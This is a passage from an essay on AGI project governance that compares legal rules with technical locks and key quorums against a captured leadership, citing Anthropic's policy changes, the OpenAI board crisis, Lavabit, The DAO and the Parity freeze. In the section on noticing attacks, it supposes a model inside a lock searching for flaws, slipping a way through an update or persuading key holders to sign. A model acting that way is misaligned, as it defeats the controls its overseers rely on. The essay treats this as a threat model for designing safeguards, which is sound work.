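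A single project has some practical advantages over a global treaty. It does not have to wait for the world to replace its chips, and Petrie and Aarne note that a secure enclosure could in principle be as large as a data centre. The outside guards that enclaves need could then protect the guarantee processors too. The project's leaders might still rent ordinary chips elsewhere, so the charter would need agreements with the main cloud companies, or a government that monitored large purchases.

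The simplest version would not require new chips. Sastry and colleagues note that many cloud companies already run software that enforces rules across a data centre. An AGI project could rent all its compute from such a company, under a contract that allowed large jobs to start only with the signatures of outside parties. This would be weaker than a technical lock, because the cloud company's managers and engineers could still bypass the software. However, the project's chief executive would have no authority to order them to do so.

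## Whether rules in code resist a captured leadership better than legal rules

A contract with a cloud company protects a charter only if the company honours it or a court enforces it. Supporters of technical locks want a restraint that depends on neither. Their argument has three premises:

1. Leaders who have captured a project can delay, reinterpret or ignore its legal rules.
2. A technical lock keeps working even when the people who ought to enforce the rules don't want to.
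3. The leaders cannot remove the lock before others notice.

If all three premises are true, rules in code should resist leadership capture better than legal rules. "Legal rules" here means every rule that people have to enforce, from a company's policy to an act of Congress. The argument also requires that the people who notice an attack on the lock can do something about it.

### Getting around legal rules

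Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can change its own rules. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, analyses the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

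Anthropic gave several reasons. The danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

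The board approved the change openly, and there is no sign that anyone had captured the company, but a captured leadership could use the same procedure. The chief executive and one other officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust, which cannot veto them. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

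The new policy still contains a narrower promise to delay. It applies, for example, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A leader could therefore escape it without amending the policy, by concluding that the lead is no longer significant.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepted, however, that the company had let people think it was more tightly bound. He thinks a rigid commitment helps prevent wrong decisions if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing.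 He expected the old policy's next security requirements to force a pause, possibly for years, which he thought would do little good if other companies carried on. He would like people to judge each change on its merits.

This is a good argument for giving a well-meaning leadership some flexibility. But a leadership with bad intentions could give the same reasons, because there will nearly always be a competitor to point to and a test with an ambiguous result. Outsiders can judge a change on its merits only if they know roughly what the company knows. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In a second post, he concluded that the policy rests on trust because the company can change its contents at any time.

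Nine months later Anthropic slowed down without any pledge requiring it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, delayed training of the next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases. The shares rose by about 7% at the market open, so investors did not react badly to the decision. The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without being bound. However, the people who chose the pause can end it, and so could a successor with other aims.

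Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary restraint either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. He also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies, including his own, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a captured leadership could ignore it without breaking any law.

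OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 involved a stronger rule. The board of a non-profit controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and nobody seriously disputed their legal power to remove him. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had licences to OpenAI's technology. Many of the employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter too.

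A technical lock on the model weights might not have prevented Altman's return. If the directors had held the keys, the staff could not have used OpenAI's own copies without them, but Microsoft could still have relied on what it already had. Three of the four directors who removed Altman gave up their seats under pressure, and they would probably have handed over any keys too. A leader with worse aims could put the same kind of pressure on key holders.

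The evidence so far supports the claim that leaders can get around legal rules, but it comes from company policies, a voluntary accord and a board that its own staff opposed. Legislation is harder to escape. Forethought points out that laws are harder to remove than internal policies, though also harder to establish. Contracts fall in between, since neither party can rewrite the terms alone. Rules that officials make without legislation can be as easy to remove as a company's. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the department could rescind it at any time.

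*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes sturdier safeguards for a project run by the US government, which the project's director could not abolish by updating a policy. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could formally dissent from a decision through a representative who kept them anonymous.

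Legal rules need people to carry them out. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's research on military coups. Singh found that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. A tenth of an army can do this by seizing a few buildings and announcing victory on the radio. The other soldiers may dislike the new rulers, but each stays quiet because nobody else is objecting.

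A project's leader could defeat a court order in a similar way, by convincing each employee and official that the others had already accepted the breach. In the past, leaders who seized power this way still needed society's cooperation afterwards. Davidson cites military rulers in Ghana who eventually handed back power because too many people were dissatisfied. A leader with enough capable AI might not need that cooperation, so legal rules are weakest in the situation that most worries people who write charters.

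### Whose goodwill a lock needs

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the best-known account of code as a form of regulation in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things constrain people's behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the physical world is built. A speed bump, for example, slows even drivers who would break a speed limit because they do not fear the police. In cyberspace, the architecture is software. It takes effect at once, without police, and constrains even people who do not know it exists.

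Lessig thought law could still control code, because governments can tell the people who write software what to write. One of his examples was a 1994 American law that required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could still tap calls. A government could similarly order a chip maker to put a back door in a charter lock. Lessig also worried that private programmers were making rules that the public had never debated.

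One of his critics, Tim Wu, compared some programmers to tax lawyers in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), because they look for gaps between what a rule was meant to achieve and what it covers. His main example was file-sharing software, whose designers tried to avoid copyright law instead of lobbying to change it. A captured leadership could look for the same kind of gap in a lock. Another critic, James Grimmelmann, argued in *Regulation by Software* (2005) that software should count as its own kind of regulation because it differs from physical architecture. People cannot choose to ignore a software rule, but the rule can be hard to see, and the whole system can fail suddenly when someone finds a bug, whereas a court that one litigant deceives still works for everyone else.

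The best argument for locks is that they change what happens when people do nothing. Suppose a leader breaks the charter and five officials could respond. Each has a 30% chance of resisting, a 10% chance of actively helping the leader and a 60% chance of staying out of it. If at least three must act to enforce a legal rule, they stop the leader only 16% of the time. If the leader instead needs three of the five to sign before a lock will open, the leader succeeds 0.9% of the time. The officials are equally willing to resist in both cases, but with the lock, staying out of it also blocks the leader. The advantage reverses when the officials have to act to stop something, such as a model that is already running, unless its licence expires automatically.

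Courts can fine a key holder who refuses to act. In June 2013 American investigators obtained an order for information about one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email company. Most people assume the customer was Edward Snowden. When the owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the investigators obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected the traffic of all of his roughly 400,000 customers. He gave them a printout in type too small to use, and the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied the keys in a usable form. He gave in after two days, closed the company the next day, and was not allowed to tell his customers why. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014.

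The investigators went to the person who held the keys instead of breaking the encryption. A quorum is harder to compel this way because each court order yields only one share, but a court can issue several orders. If three of five shares are enough and three holders live in one country, that country's courts can assemble the key. The leader of a private project cannot normally issue such orders, but a government that ran or controlled the project might obtain them in secret on national security grounds. The holders' goodwill therefore still matters, since a holder may have to defy a judge to keep the lock closed.

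Court orders can help or hinder the leader, depending on who controls the courts. A judge could hinder the leader by ordering holders not to sign, or by compelling a bribed holder to surrender a share.

The DAO is the most famous case of people overriding code that they had promised to treat as final. It was an investment fund that existed only as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and it raised about $150 million in spring 2016. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any written description of it. On 17 June, someone used a flaw in the program to divert about a third of the money. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that taking the money was legitimate because the code allowed it.

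A delay in the program's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that would return the money to the investors. About 87% of the votes cast by holders of Ethereum's currency favoured the change, although the voters held less than a tenth of the currency. On 20 July most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to the new software. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, without reversing the theft.

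Grimmelmann returned to this episode in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019), arguing that a program's meaning depends on agreement among the people who use and run it, so code cannot remove human disagreement. This seriously challenges the idea that any lock enforces itself. But the DAO's code was still fairly hard to override, because doing so took 33 days of public argument and the consent of many independent operators, any of whom could refuse. A leader could not have broken a charter in secret this way.

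Rules in code would give an AGI project much less protection if its leader controlled all the machines. The leader could then replace the software by instructing staff, or the AI systems that had taken over their work. A lock on a single project needs the cooperation of the people who maintain it, house it and hold its keys. It depends less on goodwill than a statute only if those people do not answer to the leader.

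### Noticing in time

A leader who owns the building could use maintenance as a reason to keep inspectors out of a hall, or blame a fault when the cameras are off while someone opens a server. A charter can treat any refusal or fault as a breach, so that obstruction at least serves as a warning. The leader may also appoint the engineers who maintain the lock, and those engineers could install a weakness and then report that nothing is wrong. As with key holders, who appoints the engineers matters more than how many there are.

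Outsiders also need time to respond after they notice an attack on the lock. They can be sure of stopping it only if the leaders would need longer to defeat the lock than the longest gap between inspections plus the time outsiders need to respond effectively.

Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and a court or government needs 20 days to act. If a skilled human team would take 90 days to break the lock, outsiders can stop them with at least 40 days to spare. If an AI system cuts the work to nine days, an inspection has only a 30% chance of falling within the attack. Even continuous monitoring would not help, because the leaders would finish 11 days before anyone could act.

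Advances in AI hacking directly threaten the argument for locks. In September 2026 OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and planned to limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That kind of restriction helps protect the public from criminals, but the developer still has the unrestricted model on its own computers. The heads of a leading AGI project would probably have the world's best hacking system before the lock's designers had anything similar.

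Unlike the money in a bank vault, the model inside a charter lock may be able to defeat the lock. While running, it could search for flaws in the program around it, help write an update that engineers later install, or persuade a key holder to sign. It might do this because the leader told it to, or because its training had gone wrong and given it an aim of its own. The designers would have settled the lock's hardware years earlier, while the project kept training better models. If those models also helped design the next lock, nobody could be confident that they had not left a way through it.

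Nolan reports that rumours circulated in November 2026 that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company has not confirmed them, and some experts dismissed the claims as overblown or based on mistaken information. Such a breakthrough could let a leader forge the signatures that most proposed locks rely on. Anyone with too few shares of a secret split by Shamir's method still could not recover it from those shares, but a leader could attack the enclave or the software that combines them.

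Defenders can use the same AI systems to look for flaws before attackers do. Forethought recommends giving powerful hacking abilities to the people who secure critical systems before releasing them more widely, and having a dedicated team try to break a project's protections under realistic conditions. A lock that runs on a small, separate device, with a published design and no connection to the model, is harder to attack than one inside a large data centre's software. To test a lock that enforces a charter, defenders would need access to the leader's best system, or to a rival's system of similar ability. Outsiders with older tools might miss a serious flaw even if they tested the lock honestly.

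Outside observers can help people notice an attack sooner. Amodei says that by November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. Its February policy also includes a plan to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. These measures would make a secret attack harder, but the leaders decide who has access and who reads the logs, unless a law or contract says otherwise. They could remove the evaluators before attacking, which would warn people but not stop the attack.

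Noticing a breach is also less useful if nobody expects others to act. In Singh's account of coups, people who privately oppose the new rulers stay silent because they cannot tell how many others agree with them. A public alarm from an independently run device could help, because everyone would learn of the breach at the same time and know that everyone else had too. A leader could try to dismiss the alarm as a technical fault, so the device would need a record of very few false alarms.

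### Rules that need judgement

A technical lock can check a signature, a date, a count of operations or a program's fingerprint, but not whether a decision serves OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The more a rule matters, the less likely it is that such checks can enforce it. Grimmelmann places software at the far rules end of the scale between precise rules and broad standards.

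Even rules that sound technical can require judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse found in September 2025 that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would require its fourth level of safeguards. xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. Anthropic's later trouble with its biological thresholds suggests that unfinished drafting does not fully explain these gaps. If Anthropic had enforced its 2023 pledge with a technical lock, someone would still have had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

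Some rules have a part that a device can enforce and a part that people must decide. Nolan reports that Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. A device can count the days and refuse to load the new model until they have passed. It cannot determine whether a model is "significantly more powerful", so it would have to apply the waiting period to every new model or accept an outside body's signed decision.

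In that second arrangement, a particular body applies the charter's standard, and the lock protects its right to do so by requiring its signature. Protecting that right may be the most useful thing code can do for a rule like "for the benefit of humanity". The standard is then only as good as the people who interpret it, and a leader will try to influence them instead of attacking the hardware.

The alternative is to replace the broad standard with something measurable, such as a limit on compute. Karnofsky warned that people who think a requirement unreasonable may try to meet its letter instead of its spirit. A captured leadership would do this deliberately, as Wu's tax lawyers do. If a company divided one large model into ten smaller ones to stay under the limit, a judge could ask why, but a device that counts operations would allow all ten.

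AI might eventually apply broad standards more reliably than any simple device. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but some of the most dangerous acts, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal. A model that judged the conduct of the project's leaders would have to be out of their control, as would an AI system acting as a second approver.

### Five points of comparison

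| | Legal rule | Technical lock |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually takes effect after the breach, in days to years | Blocks the act immediately |
| Visibility | Anyone can read it, but breaches may be secret | Only experts can read it, but devices can report tampering |
| Interpretation | People can apply it to cases nobody foresaw, or twist it | The same every time, including when the result is absurd |
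| Cost of breach | Fines, dismissal or prison, if someone enforces them | Time, money and risk of discovery before the leader gains anything |
| Outside force | Needs courts, police and obedient staff at the time of the breach | Needs guarded machines, honest suppliers and holders free to refuse |

The clearest advantage of locks is speed. Investigators needed about 40 days to get usable keys from Lavabit, partly because the judge had to hear Levison's objections. But institutions can act faster than they usually do. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. A project could prepare for emergencies by agreeing in advance who decides, how to reach them and what they may do before a full hearing.

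The difference between legal penalties and technical locks matters most if the project's leaders might gain a decisive strategic advantage. A fine or prison sentence deters only people who expect someone to be able to impose it afterwards. A lock takes effort to defeat before the breach, so it can still deter a leader who expects to be beyond punishment later. But the effort required can fall sharply as the project's AI improves, whereas the length of a prison sentence does not.

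Legal rules and rules in code each have an advantage in visibility. Citizens can read a statute, but only specialists can check what a technical lock does, so most people would have to trust them. However, a secret court order kept Lavabit's customers from knowing that the government had used the law to get the service's keys, while a device that continuously reports its own state might have made a change of control obvious.

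### Using law and locks together

Legal rules and rules in code can each cover some of the other's weaknesses. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could hold a signing key as well as legal authority. To train a forbidden model, a director would then have to both break the law and defeat the hardware lock, and could not rely on staff ignoring the board. The lock would hold while the board went to court, and the court could decide questions that the hardware could not.

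In the earlier condition, the lock increases A, the time an attack takes, and the law reduces R, the time outsiders need to respond. A statute could order the electricity supplier to cut the power as soon as two independent devices reported tampering. If that reduced the response time from 20 days to one, daily inspections would be enough against an attack lasting more than two days. Without the lock, the attack would not be delayed, so the supplier would have no time to act.

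Law can also protect the people a lock depends on. It could make it a crime to tamper with the devices or threaten a holder, prevent the project from dismissing its inspectors, and pay the holders from public funds. It could require a judge to hear any demand for a key share in public and notify the other holders, so that a government could not collect a quorum of key shares through secret orders. Government contracts for AI may be the quickest place to start, since Forethought considers them relatively easy to implement. It also notes that Congress must pass defence and intelligence bills every year, which gives supporters a regular chance to add such terms.

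Suppose that a legal rule fails to stop a captured leadership 60% of the time, a lock fails 40% of the time, and either is enough if it works. If the failures are independent, both fail 24% of the time. But some events could defeat both, such as a government taking the leader's side, ordering the holders to sign and telling the police not to intervene. If that happened in 20% of cases, and the individual failure rates stayed the same and the failures were otherwise independent, both would fail 30% of the time. The combination would still fail less often than the lock alone, but the advantage would be smaller than if the failures were fully independent.

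If the law had to authorise every use of the lock, whoever controlled the law would also control the lock. A charter can reduce this risk by choosing key holders under several legal systems, so that no single government could compel a quorum. The project's home government might refuse to accept that, particularly if it saw the model as a military asset. Founders would have the best chance of getting its agreement before the project became valuable enough for the government to want sole control.

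## Errors that a lock makes permanent, and ways to keep them correctable

If no single government or chief executive can open a lock, none can repair it alone. A lock that stops a captured leadership from changing a rule will also slow down an honest leadership that has found a mistake in the rule. The harm from this delay depends on the kind of mistake.

The people who draft a charter may choose the wrong rule, or they may choose a sensible rule and write faulty code to enforce it. Even if the code is sound, the world may change until the rule no longer does what they intended. The key holders may lose their keys, so that nobody can apply the rule. They may also sell their signatures to the leader or refuse to sign until someone pays them.

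In 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge to pause because, by its account, events had made the pledge outdated. A technical lock would have kept the pledge in force whether or not the company's reasons were good.

Clear public cases of key holders turning against the organisation they serve are harder to find than cases of the other kinds of error. The collapse of the cryptocurrency bridge Multichain comes closest, but the court that heard a customer's claim made no finding about who moved the assets.

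### The cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is a professional society for people who study encryption. It votes through Helios, an online system that keeps ballots encrypted until the election's trustees decrypt the result together. For the 2025 election, three members of the election committee each held part of the key.

On 21 November IACR (2025) announced that one trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key, in what it called an honest mistake. The other two had supplied theirs, as the election's public page showed, but the voting system, Helios, needed all three. The committee cancelled the election and started another the same day, with the same candidates and voter list, to run until 20 December.

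The committee had wanted to prevent any two trustees from working out the result, or reading anyone's vote, by themselves. heise online's *WTF* remarks that a group of cryptographers apparently saw collusion as a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Suppose each trustee independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of losing their part. Under the original 3-of-3 rule, the chance of a successful conspiracy is 0.1% and the chance of a lock-out is 27%. Under the 2-of-3 rule the committee promised to adopt, both are 2.8%.

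So the lost key exposed a second error, which was choosing a quorum that could not be met with one key missing. An organisation can use such a rule for years without noticing the flaw, because it does no harm until somebody loses a key.

The new quorum could not decrypt the old ballots, because the voters had encrypted them under a key that needed all three parts. Changing a rule helps only with what people lock afterwards, unless they built a way to recover the earlier material before they lost access to it. The association lost little because its members could vote again, but an AGI project that lost the key to its model weights would have to pay for another training run.

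### The Parity wallet freeze

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered wallets that required several owners to approve any transfer of money. The rule was sensible, but Parity made a mistake in the code.

Each wallet was a small program that relied on one shared program, called the library, for most of its functions. The law firm Proskauer explains that Parity released the library on 20 July 2017 to fix the flaw behind a theft the previous day. But Parity left the library without an owner, so anyone could claim it. According to its own account, quoted by the security company Sophos, Parity had received a recommendation to change the code but took it for an enhancement and left it for a later regular update.

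On 6 November a user called devops199 claimed ownership of the library and then ran the command that deleted it. The user said it was an accident. The deletion froze 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. The owners still had their keys and the public ledger still showed the money, but each wallet now passed its instructions to an empty address, where nothing happened.

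In principle the repair was simple, since it only required putting a working library back at the same address. Ethereum's rules did not allow this, so the people who run its computers would have had to adopt new rules together, a change known as a hard fork. If some refused, the ledger could split in two, as it had after the theft from The DAO in 2016.

Parity's first proposals, in December 2017, would have let people revive deleted programs in general. Hacking Distributed (2017), a computer science blog, objected that this would break a guarantee on which other programs relied, that the code at an address could change only by disappearing. If a deleted program could come back with different code, developers of other programs could no longer be sure what they were dealing with. CoinDesk's *'Clear and Loud': Parity to Drop First Bid for Frozen Ether Fix* (2017) reported that Parity dropped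 these proposals after critical feedback.

In 2018 a Parity employee, Afri Schoedon, proposed a narrower fix, *EIP-999*, which would have restored the library at that one address, with a patch so that nobody could claim or delete it again. In the discussion, one participant compared such proposals to court cases, because they set precedents. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has 'no intention of splitting Ethereum' over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports that opponents feared the fork would damage Ethereum's reputation for being unchangeable and leave two rival ledgers.

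A poll that weighted votes by wealth found a slim majority against rescuing the money. Critics said people could game the result by moving coins between accounts. One Reddit user pointed out that victims could vote with the frozen money, including more than 306,000 ether belonging to Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder, Gavin Wood. Parity then said it had no intention of splitting Ethereum, and the money stayed frozen.

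People still disagree about why the rescue failed. *EIP-XXXX*, a more recent proposal written on behalf of the owners, argues that voters rejected one design, which named a single address and had no procedure for consent or challenge. It proposes a general rule for any shared library that an outsider destroys. One route to approval would require consent from the owners of at least half of the frozen ether, with less than 10% opposed. The proposal stresses that most of the victims had nothing to do with Parity, which is true by headcount. But on Brave New Coin's figures, the Polkadot wallet holds about 60% of the ether, so its owner could meet the 50% requirement alone. One reply predicted that developers would give the proposal little attention because it would set a precedent.

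The same thread discusses restoring the library without anyone's permission by searching for a new program whose address matches the old one. A million chips, each testing a billion addresses a second, would need about 5 × 10^25 years to find one.

Parity could have avoided this by keeping the power to replace the library. But whoever held that power could also have installed a version that emptied every wallet. An AGI project's engineers would face the same choice with the software that enforces a charter. If they can repair it without outsiders' consent, a leader who commands them can also have them change it without that consent.

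### How the errors would look in an AGI project

A capability threshold is the charter rule most likely to become outdated quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o1 model scored 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that its successor o3 scored 25% a few months later. A lock that required a board's signature for any model scoring above 20% would have gone from irrelevant to binding within those months. Once every new model scored above 20%, the threshold would no longer help the board decide which ones were dangerous.

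A threshold based on compute becomes outdated less visibly. In September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse reported that the companies' own frameworks called for new safety tests when "effective compute" grew by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the number of operations. If better methods keep halving the compute needed about every eight months, as they have historically, a project could reach these levels of growth in about 8, 16 and 21 months without using more operations, and a lock that counted only operations would not detect the change.

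She recommends that a project review such thresholds regularly. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect states to monitor and renegotiate the thresholds that decide which chips their rules cover. A threshold can also turn out too strict, for example if researchers later find that a type of model is harmless. Honest staff might then get used to working around the lock.

A veto does the most damage when a safety fix is urgent. Suppose four of five key holders must approve every new model. After a release, researchers find that users can trick the model into giving instructions for making a weapon. Engineers retrain it in two days, but the chips treat the corrected version as a new model and will not run it without four signatures. One holder is in hospital, and another refuses to sign without a seat on the board. The dangerous version already has its signatures, so it can stay in service until a fourth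 holder approves the fix.

The project could withdraw the old model without anyone's approval, unless the lock also controlled withdrawals. That would protect the public from the flaw but cut off hospitals and other customers who relied on the model. A charter could instead let two holders approve an emergency fix for a few days. But a captured leadership could call almost any change a fix, and would then need to win over two holders instead of four.

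The worst error to lock in may be a flawed alignment target, the description of the values and behaviour that developers train a model to have. Suppose the target requires the model to defer to the project's director whenever its other instructions conflict. This might do no harm for years. If somebody then gained control over the director, they would also gain influence over the model, and a lock on the target would prevent developers from removing the rule.

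The voting rules in Forethought's proposal for an international project would make it hard for one government to impose its own values, but they would also let any four founders, or the United States alone, block a correction to the target. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and his draft treaty would require members to replace it with definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

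Even a unanimous vote might come too late if the model were more capable than the people correcting it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that losing control of such a system would be irreversible, and recommends that a project keep the option to abandon rapid development if the evidence no longer supports it. A rule requiring the project to finish would remove that option.

### A test of whether a lock is worth having

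A lock is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it makes permanent. In symbols:

π × L × s > ε × D × (1 − r)

On the left, π is the chance of leadership capture, L is the loss it would cause, and s is the share of that loss the lock would prevent. On the right, ε is the chance that the rule is wrong, D is the damage a wrong rule would do, and r is the share of errors that people could still fix through the amendment path.

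Suppose there is a 5% chance of a capture that would do the public 100 arbitrary units of harm, and the lock would prevent 60% of that harm. The lock's expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 × 0.6 = 3 units. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the rule is wrong, and that a wrong rule does 20 units of harm. Without an amendment path, the expected harm from a wrong rule is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so the lock is not worth having. An amendment path that can fix half the errors reduces that harm to 2 units, which makes the lock worthwhile. With these figures, people have to be able to fix at least a quarter of the errors for the lock to break even.

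An amendment path can also help a captured leadership, which lowers s. The table shows the effect of changing one or more of the figures.

| Case | Harm prevented | Harm made permanent | Worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| No amendment path (r = 0) | 3 | 4 | No |
| Leaders exploit the path, so s falls to 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| No path, but a wrong rule costs only 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
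| A wrong rule is as bad as capture (D = 100) | 3 | 10 | No |

The fourth row would suit a rule that delays new models while outsiders examine them. A mistake in that rule would lose the project some time and revenue, so the project can reasonably make the rule very hard to change. The last row is closer to an alignment target. If a wrong target is as bad as a capture, the project should not lock it in unless people can still correct nearly all errors. Even a 100% effective lock would bring a benefit of only 5 and a harm of 10.

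It helps to estimate the expected damage from each type of error separately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threshold becomes unsuitable over time, doing 4 units of damage, and that the key holders can fix nine tenths of such cases. The expected damage is 0.2 units. If there is a 1% chance that the holders permanently lose the keys, doing 60 units of damage that nobody can repair, the expected damage is 0.6 units. Because the expected damage from losing the keys is three times as high, the project should put more effort into keeping spare keys than into getting the threshold exactly right.

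Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and people who want a lock can always choose a high enough value for π. The test also treats capture and error as if they had separate causes. Rapid progress in AI would raise the chance of capture and make the rules age faster, so both sides of the inequality could grow. The test is still useful for finding out which guess matters. In the original example, someone who puts the chance of capture below 3.3% should oppose the lock, and someone who puts it above 6.7% should accept it even without an amendment path. Between those figures, the decision depends on how many errors people can fix.

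### How much to lock

A charter can restrict a decision without locking it completely. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this kind of partial commitment using a person who must divide money between spending and saving. The person will later learn more about how badly they need the money, so they want to keep their options open, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend, so they want to rule some options out. They must decide in advance which options to leave available.

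The economists treat it as a problem between an earlier self, who sets the rules, and a later self, who knows the true need but cares too little about the future. The later self can always claim that the need is urgent, so the rules cannot simply allow more spending when it is really needed.

"Commitment vs. Flexibility" shows that the best set of options for a saver always sets a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions this floor is the only restriction needed, and the person should be free to choose any amount above it.

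In a numerical example built on their model, someone has 100 to divide between spending now and saving. Spending c now and saving the rest is worth θ × log c + log(100 − c), where θ measures how urgent the need to spend is and is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. When the time comes, temptation makes the person count the second term at only 80% of its value. The best floor on savings is then 44.4, which caps spending at 55.6.

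| Need (θ) | Best spending, judged beforehand | Spending without a rule | Spending with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The floor allows modest overspending when the need is small, because correcting it would remove useful freedom. When the need is greatest, the floor keeps spending below even the ideal amount. This does harm, but less on average than letting everyone who claims an emergency spend 60 or more.

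The published condition for a simple floor to be best is that, below the point where the floor starts to bind, F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ) never falls as θ rises. F(θ) is the chance that the need is no greater than θ, f(θ) is the density at θ, and β is the weight the tempted self gives the future, 0.8 in the example. In practice, levels of need must not become rare too suddenly as need rises. If most needs are ordinary and a few are extreme, with little in between, it may be better to forbid some intermediate choices as well.

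Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results in the original paper. They showed that the best arrangement can involve "money-burning", in which the person gives up some resources for nothing, and that this can apply even to people with the most urgent need. This waste makes people who do not need an exception less likely to ask for one.

The theory applies to a charter if the leaders' bias has a known direction, such as releasing models too early or keeping too much control for themselves. Amador and colleagues extend it to rules that protect other people, such as minimum schooling laws. An AGI project's charter could require at least 30 days of outside testing before a release, or reserve at least 10% of compute for safety research, and leave the leaders free to do more. The leaders would keep discretion over many things that outsiders cannot judge,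 and a minimum that is somewhat wrong does little damage.

A charter could also allow exceptions that carry a penalty. For example, a project that released a fix before the 30 days were over might have to stop all training for a month. Honest leaders facing a dangerous flaw might gladly accept that. The same penalty would not deter a leader who expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage from the release, so the rule would still need a limit that no one could exceed by accepting a penalty.

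Circumstances also persist, which complicates a one-time choice of rule. Halac and Yared apply the same reasoning to governments that tend to overspend, where a shock in one year makes another more likely in the next. They note that a fiscal constitution cannot cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best. They found that a government would later choose a different rule from the one it chose at the start, even if its preferences had not changed. An AGI project that reopened its charter every year would therefore be regularly tempted to loosen it, while one that never reopened its charter could not use what it had learned to revise it.

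### What each remedy gives back to a captured leadership

Designers can make a lock's errors easier to correct, but every method also gives a captured leadership something.

A **recovery quorum** is a second group, usually larger and appointed separately, that can restore access when too few of the ordinary holders can act. A charter might let any three of five ordinary holders release a model and any six of nine recovery holders replace lost keys. If each person independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that both groups have too few members available is 0.007%, compared with 0.86% for the ordinary holders alone. The recovery group has to be set up before anyone loses a key, as the IACR committee learned.

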